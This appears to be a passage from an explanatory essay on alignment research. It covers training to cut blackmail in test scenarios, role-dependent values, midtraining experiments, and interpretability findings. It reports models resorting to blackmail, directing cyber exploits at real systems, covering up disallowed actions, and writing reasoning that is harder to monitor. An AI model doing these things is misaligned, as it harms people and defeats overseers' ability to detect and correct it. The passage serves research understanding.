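Training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice produced the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though these conversations were much less like the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. In contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

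In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs that behave well, none of which were about the test scenarios. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Some results suggest that a model's values depend on the role it is playing. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?". Kutasov and colleagues found that this gap persisted even in Opus 4.5. This looks more like a collection of dispositions that different contexts bring out than the single fixed goal, or "wrapper", that nostalgebraist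 doubted.

Research on Claude in ordinary use also finds that it expresses many values. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 700,000 conversations, which identified more than 3,000 distinct values in Claude's replies. The newer study, of 300,000 conversations, summarises the main patterns with four scales, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour. These scales may be enough to describe how models differ in tone and emphasis, but they are not an objective that the models maximise. The values a model expresses in conversation may also differ from whatever guides its actions elsewhere.

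Other experiments with documents have been less successful. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described training a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well. A second version was trained on the same number of documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third skipped this step. All three then received the same further training in reasoning. The first version chose better answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. But in most conversation tests it did about as well as the second version, and when the models acted as agents, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

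This does not directly contradict Kutasov and colleagues, because OpenAI used fictional scenarios rather than explanations of a constitution, and deliberately left out the safety training that would normally follow. The comparison suggests that the content of the documents and the later training both matter, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell which mattered most.

If training changes behaviour only in situations like those it covered, developers might find a simple objective just as hard to install by the same methods. A model trained to favour paperclips in conversations about factories might not favour them when repairing software.

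Training has not eliminated unwanted behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, now aims in part to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers who want to know what goals such models pursue will have to rely less on what the models write and more on their internal activity.
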